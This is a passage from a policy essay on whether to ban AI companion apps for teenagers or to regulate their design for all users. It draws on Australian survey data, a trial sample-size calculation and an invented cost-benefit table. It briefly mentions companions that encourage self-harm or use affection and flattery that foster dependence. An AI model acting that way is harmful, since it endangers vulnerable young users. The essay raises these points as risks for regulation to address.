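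A ban on AI companions could be easier than one on social media in some ways and harder in others. A teenager who leaves Instagram loses touch with friends who stay, but she can stop using a companion app whether or not anyone else does, so peer pressure should be a smaller obstacle. However, she could ask a general chatbot to play the same character. Increased secrecy would be a more serious problem, because a parent who doesn't know about a companion can't notice that it is encouraging self-harm. In Australia, the fall in parents' awareness appeared only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds.

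The Australian results give only hints about whether an age limit restores time with people. Between 25% and 39% of each age group in Barnes and colleagues' study thought they were spending more time on outdoor play and recreation, and far fewer thought they were spending less. This was also true of the 16-year-olds, whom the law doesn't restrict, so the law may not be the reason. The results also show no sign that teenagers turned to AI instead. Holt (2026) reports in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that the regulator found no statistically significant change in chatbot use, and more of Barnes and colleagues' participants said they had cut back on AI companions than said they had increased their use.

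### Should lawmakers wait for proof?

Supporters of a limit can accept nearly all of these criticisms and still object that they set too high a standard of proof. Proving lasting harm would take a decade or more. If researchers began following 13-year-olds today, the products would change many times before those children turned 25, and no ethics committee would let researchers assign children to a companion they expected to do permanent damage. A lawmaker who insists on such proof is in practice deciding to allow the product.

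This is a good argument against waiting for certainty, but it doesn't excuse the lack of easier evidence, such as short trials in which willing teenagers and adults give up AI companions, or comparisons of places that introduce limits at different times.

A second reply is that lasting harm deserves more weight than a temporary loss. Lawmakers can repeal a limit in three years if it turns out to be unnecessary, but they can't give someone back a missed stage of development. This reasoning is sound if missing the experience is irreversible, which would make adolescence a critical period. But even the adolescent research that supporters cite mostly claims only heightened sensitivity. The loss from a limit isn't fully reversible either, since a lonely 14-year-old who goes without comfort for three years doesn't get those years back. Lawmakers also learn from a temporary limit only if they pay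 for research while it is in force.

The third reply is that companies should have to show that their products are safe. Gill wants to replace "ship and see" with "prove and then scale", so that a company must present credible evidence of no net harm, with special attention to vulnerable boys, before expanding. Companies have the users, the data and the money, and they profit from the risk. This is the most persuasive of the three replies, and it works even if there are no sensitive periods.

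An age limit needs a standard that a safe product could meet. *Growing better brains?* (Lowe, Lee and Macvarish, 2015) describes how parts of Europe began advising pregnant women not to drink at all because nobody could prove that light or moderate drinking was completely safe, even though there was no evidence that it was harmful. No trial can prove complete safety, so a rule that required it would in effect be a permanent ban.

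A regulator could instead ask a company to rule out harm above a stated size. Suppose it wanted to rule out an increase in loneliness of more than 0.10 standard deviations. If the product actually had no effect, a trial would have an 80% chance of meeting that standard with about

people per group = 2 × (1.64 + 0.84)² / 0.10² = 1,230

or roughly 2,500 people in total. (The 1.64 replaces the 1.96 in the earlier formula because the company has to rule out harm in only one direction.) That is easily within reach of a large company. The trial would cover only months of use, so a cautious regulator would let the company expand in stages and keep following the first users.

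### What precaution costs

Precaution can have downsides, though people who favour it sometimes speak as if it had none. An invented example shows what the case for an age limit depends on. Suppose 1,000 teenagers would use a companion, and we measure gains and losses in points, where one point is a noticeably better year for one teenager.

- Of the 1,000, 100 are lonely and gain one point each from the companion, or 100 in total.
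- There is a probability p that companions do lasting harm. If they do, 50 users lose 10 points each, or 500 in total.
- Age checks cost everyone 20 points in inconvenience and lost privacy.

The expected gain from an age limit is then

gain = share of users kept out × (500p − 100) − 20

A design rule would leave the companion available to everyone but make it less manipulative. Suppose the rule prevented half the lasting harm, removed a fifth of the benefit and needed no age checks. Its expected gain would be 250p − 20.

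| Policy | p = 10% | p = 30% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age limit that everyone obeys | −70 | +30 | +130 |
| Age limit that keeps out a fifth of users | −30 | −10 | +10 |
| Design rule for all users | +5 | +55 | +105 |

With these numbers, a limit that everyone obeys is worth having if p is above 24%, and it is better than the design rule if p is above 40%. A limit that keeps out only a fifth, which is about how far account ownership fell in Australia, is worth having only if p is above 40%.

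Precaution looks much better if the possible harm is more serious. If each of the 50 lost 50 points, a fully obeyed limit would be worth having at a probability of only 5%. So two people can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about a limit, because one is thinking of somewhat fewer friendships at 25 and the other of a life without close relationships. The small effects found so far in adults and in studies of social media make the milder outcome more likely for most users, but they provide little evidence about the heaviest users.

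The example leaves out who gets past the limit. If the loneliest teenagers try hardest to get around it, an imperfect limit will mainly keep out casual users, who had little to gain or lose. Lonely teenagers may also be the ones at risk. Gill cites a British survey in which a quarter of vulnerable children said they used chatbots because they had nobody else to talk to, compared with 9% of all children. He argues that both the benefits and the dangers are concentrated in this group, and that a blanket ban could take away the only "listening ear" some of them have.

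The calculation also doesn't depend on age. If the same numbers were true of 30-year-olds, it would favour banning companions for them too. A supporter who wants to restrict only minors has to show that the harm is greater for minors, or argue that adults are entitled to take risks that children aren't. The second argument is respectable and underlies many age limits, but it doesn't depend on sensitive periods.

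### Changing the product for everyone

Rules on design protect people whom an age limit misses, including a 13-year-old who gives a false date of birth and a 19-year-old who has just left home. They are also a better choice when nobody knows whether timing matters. If the harm depends on total use rather than age, an age limit only postpones it, while a less addictive product reduces it for everyone.

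Several writers who worry most about development prefer this approach. Neugnot-Cerioli wants rules about how a model behaves, whatever the product is called, because a general chatbot "can become a companion in private". Gill suggests that companions keep quiet hours on school nights, remember conversations only if the user chooses, and prompt users to take small steps such as texting a classmate. He also wants them to intervene more when they detect signs of dependence or withdrawal. For young children, Grindal proposes standards that would make machines disclose what they are and discourage features that exploit weak self-control.

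Applying the protections to everyone also takes something away from adults. A widower who enjoys an affectionate companion may not want it to keep suggesting that he call his daughter. A company could let adults switch the protections off, but then it would have to check ages again, at least for those who ask. Features that nobody defends, such as encouraging self-harm, are easy to forbid for everyone, but affection and flattery are harder to forbid.

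Design rules also do less to stop companions from displacing other activities. A chatbot that disagrees with its user and admits to being a machine can still take up three hours of an evening. If companions did severe and lasting damage to teenagers in particular, a less harmful version might still do too much damage, and keeping teenagers away from companions would be the better policy.

There is also little evidence for specific design rules. Children aged 11 to 15 feel closer to a chatbot that uses affectionate language, but nobody has shown that removing the affection leaves them with more friends. A company could test this by giving a plainer version to some users of each age, chosen at random, and asking all users a few months later how much time they spend with other people. A larger effect on 15-year-olds than on 30-year-olds would be the first direct evidence that the risk from AI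 companions differs by age. The company couldn't make that comparison if an age limit had already excluded 15-year-olds.
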